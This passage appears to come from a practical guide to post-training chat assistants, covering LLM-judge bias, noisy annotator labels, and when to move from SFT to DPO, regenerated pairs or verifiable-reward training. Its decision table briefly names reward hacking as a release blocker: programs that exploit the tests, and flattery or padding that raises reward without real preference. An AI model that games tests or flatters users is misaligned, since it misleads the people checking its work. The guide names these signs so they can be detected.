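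Hiding the models' names doesn't solve this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding them removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text. If Qwen wrote the chosen responses in the assistant's DPO data, a Qwen judge might favour the DPO model for sounding like Qwen. The team should use a judge from a family that neither wrote nor scored the training data.

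The choice of judge matters less when the team is tuning one method on one dataset. In Mahadik and colleagues' tests, Qwen and Gemma judges ranked DPO settings very similarly for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. A good approach is to use a judge to narrow down the candidates, showing it each pair in both orders, and have people make the final comparison.

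### When annotators disagree

Human labels are noisy too. Nie and colleagues took a set of response pairs from Meta's character chats and had three annotators compare the responses in each pair. They trained reward models on different versions of the labels, then tested the models both against one randomly chosen label per pair and on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
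|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training appeared to achieve almost nothing when measured on single labels, but it improved accuracy by about four points on unanimous labels. When annotators are evenly split, no reward model can predict a single annotator's choice better than chance, so those pairs dilute any improvement. A second type of reward model, which reads both responses together, gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels and 5.0 to 5.8 on unanimous ones.

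Training on one random label per pair worked as well as training on unanimous pairs. A team should therefore collect one label for each training pair and pay for three only on the pairs it uses to test a reward model or judge. Nie and colleagues caution that they studied engagement, which is subjective, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement among training labels.

When measuring a win rate between two assistants, it is usually better to collect more prompts than more labels per prompt. Suppose three annotators label each pair of replies, and each independently has a 55% chance of preferring the new model's reply. All three would agree on about 26% of pairs, and 65% of those would favour the new model. Detecting that preference from the unanimous pairs alone would take about 350 pairs in total, or 1,050 labels. With one label per pair, it would take about 780 labels.

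### The assistant's sequence of decisions

The thresholds below are proposals for the assistant, not published standards. "Wins the comparison" means winning at least 418 of 780 human comparisons on new prompts.

| Step | Symptom that justifies it | Proposed test | Regressions that block release | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Replies miss the required format or tone, even with a good system prompt | Wins the comparison against an open chat model with that prompt | A drop of more than 2 points in general knowledge | Doubling the examples no longer wins the comparison |
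| Offline DPO | Staff often find one of several sampled replies clearly better | Wins against the SFT model | Fewer refusals of unsafe requests, more refusals of harmless ones, or replies over 20% longer | New settings and new pairs both fail to win |
| Regenerated pairs | Common faults in current replies are missing from the stored pairs | Wins against equal training on the SFT model's responses | The same as for DPO, plus a drop of more than 2 points in math or code | A round fails to win |
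| Verifiable rewards for code and math | The model solves many more problems in eight attempts than in one | Gains 5 points on new problems, averaged over three runs | A chat win rate that could be below 45%, or programs that exploit the tests | Accuracy on separate tests stays flat for two checkpoints |
| Online training for chat | Regenerated pairs still help, but the gain fades before each round ends | Wins against regenerated pairs at equal cost, then raises task completion in a live test | More flattery or padding, or a drop of more than 2 points in math or code | The reward rises but people's preferences don't |

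The limits on regressions should apply to the confidence interval as well as the measured score. With 2,000 math problems and models that differ on 10% of them, the interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the measured change. A measured drop of 0.5 points passes the two-point limit, but a drop of 1 point doesn't, because the true drop could be 2.4. According to the RLHF Book, a fall of 10 to 20 points on a normally stable benchmark usually means the training setup is broken, so the team should look for a bug before blaming the method.

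Suppose the assistant's SFT model wins 470 of 780 comparisons with the open chat model, and doubling the number of training examples doesn't measurably improve it. Its replies to the same prompt still vary a lot in quality, so the team tunes DPO. The best DPO model wins 546 comparisons, but it refuses only 88% of unsafe requests, down from 95%, which blocks the release. The team replaces the preference pairs in which both replies are refusals and trains again, and the new model passes both tests.

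The new model leaves details out of its emails, so the team regenerates its pairs. After the first round, the model wins 440 comparisons. After a second, it wins only 401, so the team stops and keeps the model from the first round.

Math and code still lag. The assistant solves 52% of users' math problems on the first attempt and 78% at least once in eight attempts, so training often has a correct solution to reinforce. The team trains three models with verifiable rewards and keeps chat prompts in every batch, because training on one domain at a time can erase earlier gains, depending on the order. The three models average 7 points higher on new math problems and 6 points higher on code than three runs of the existing recipe. The candidate for release wins 382 of 780 chat comparisons with the previous version. The interval for its win rate runs from 45.5% to 52.5%, which is just inside the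 limit.

The team has no reason yet to train chat online, since the second round of regenerated pairs brought no clear gain. If later users reveal new faults and the rounds start to help again, the team should check the reward model on recent unanimous labels before training online. An accuracy of 70%, close to what Meta's reward model reached, is a reasonable minimum. During the run, the team should watch for disagreement between reward signals, which preceded V12's failure at Meta.

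### A team that should stay with offline DPO

Consider an insurer whose 200 employees use a chat model to draft letters to customers. The requests change little from month to month, and no program can check whether a letter is tactful. Offline DPO did much better than SFT, and the team is now deciding whether to build an online system.

The team runs the cheaper test first. The model trained on regenerated pairs wins 396 of 780 comparisons (50.8%), with an interval from 47.3% to 54.3%. This is compatible with a small gain but not with the 55% the team had set as its minimum. Staff read the letters that lost and find that most of the faults are outdated policy terms. Neither regenerated pairs nor GRPO would teach the model terms it has never seen, but putting the current policy text in the prompt would supply them.

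The insurer should keep offline DPO and fix the prompt. Moving to online training would have added more than $400,000 a year to the assistant's budget. The team can repeat the test if it finds new kinds of fault in the letters during its monthly checks.

### A team that should start with verifiable rewards

Another team, which is building a tool that turns questions into database queries, should go straight to RLVR. For 90% of requests, a program can run the query on a test database and compare the result with a known answer. An open chat model already writes a correct query 40% of the time, and for 75% of questions it succeeds at least once in eight attempts. Building preference pairs first would take weeks and replace an exact signal with an approximate one.

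Published results show that this is feasible. Ettinger and colleagues trained versions of Olmo 3 with RLVR directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, on math, code, precise instructions and a general mix. In Li's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a form of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. But on the harder MATH benchmark, the five methods Li compared scored within 0.6 points of each other. The database team should therefore train on questions like those its users ask, and not expect gains from training on simple queries to carry over to complex ones.

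The starting model has to succeed often enough for online training to be worthwhile. At 0.5 billion parameters, the same online method scored slightly below the best offline ones and cost 46 times as much. A proposed rule is that a team can skip to RLVR if at least 80% of its traffic has a reliable check and the starting model solves at least half of its training prompts at least once in eight attempts. If the model solves fewer than half, some SFT on correct examples should come first.

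A team that skips DPO at the start can still add it later. The Olmo 3 thinking model scored higher when DPO came before reinforcement learning. Once the checker exists, the team can build preference pairs from correct and incorrect queries with almost no extra work, then test a DPO stage against its RLVR baseline, with three runs of each.
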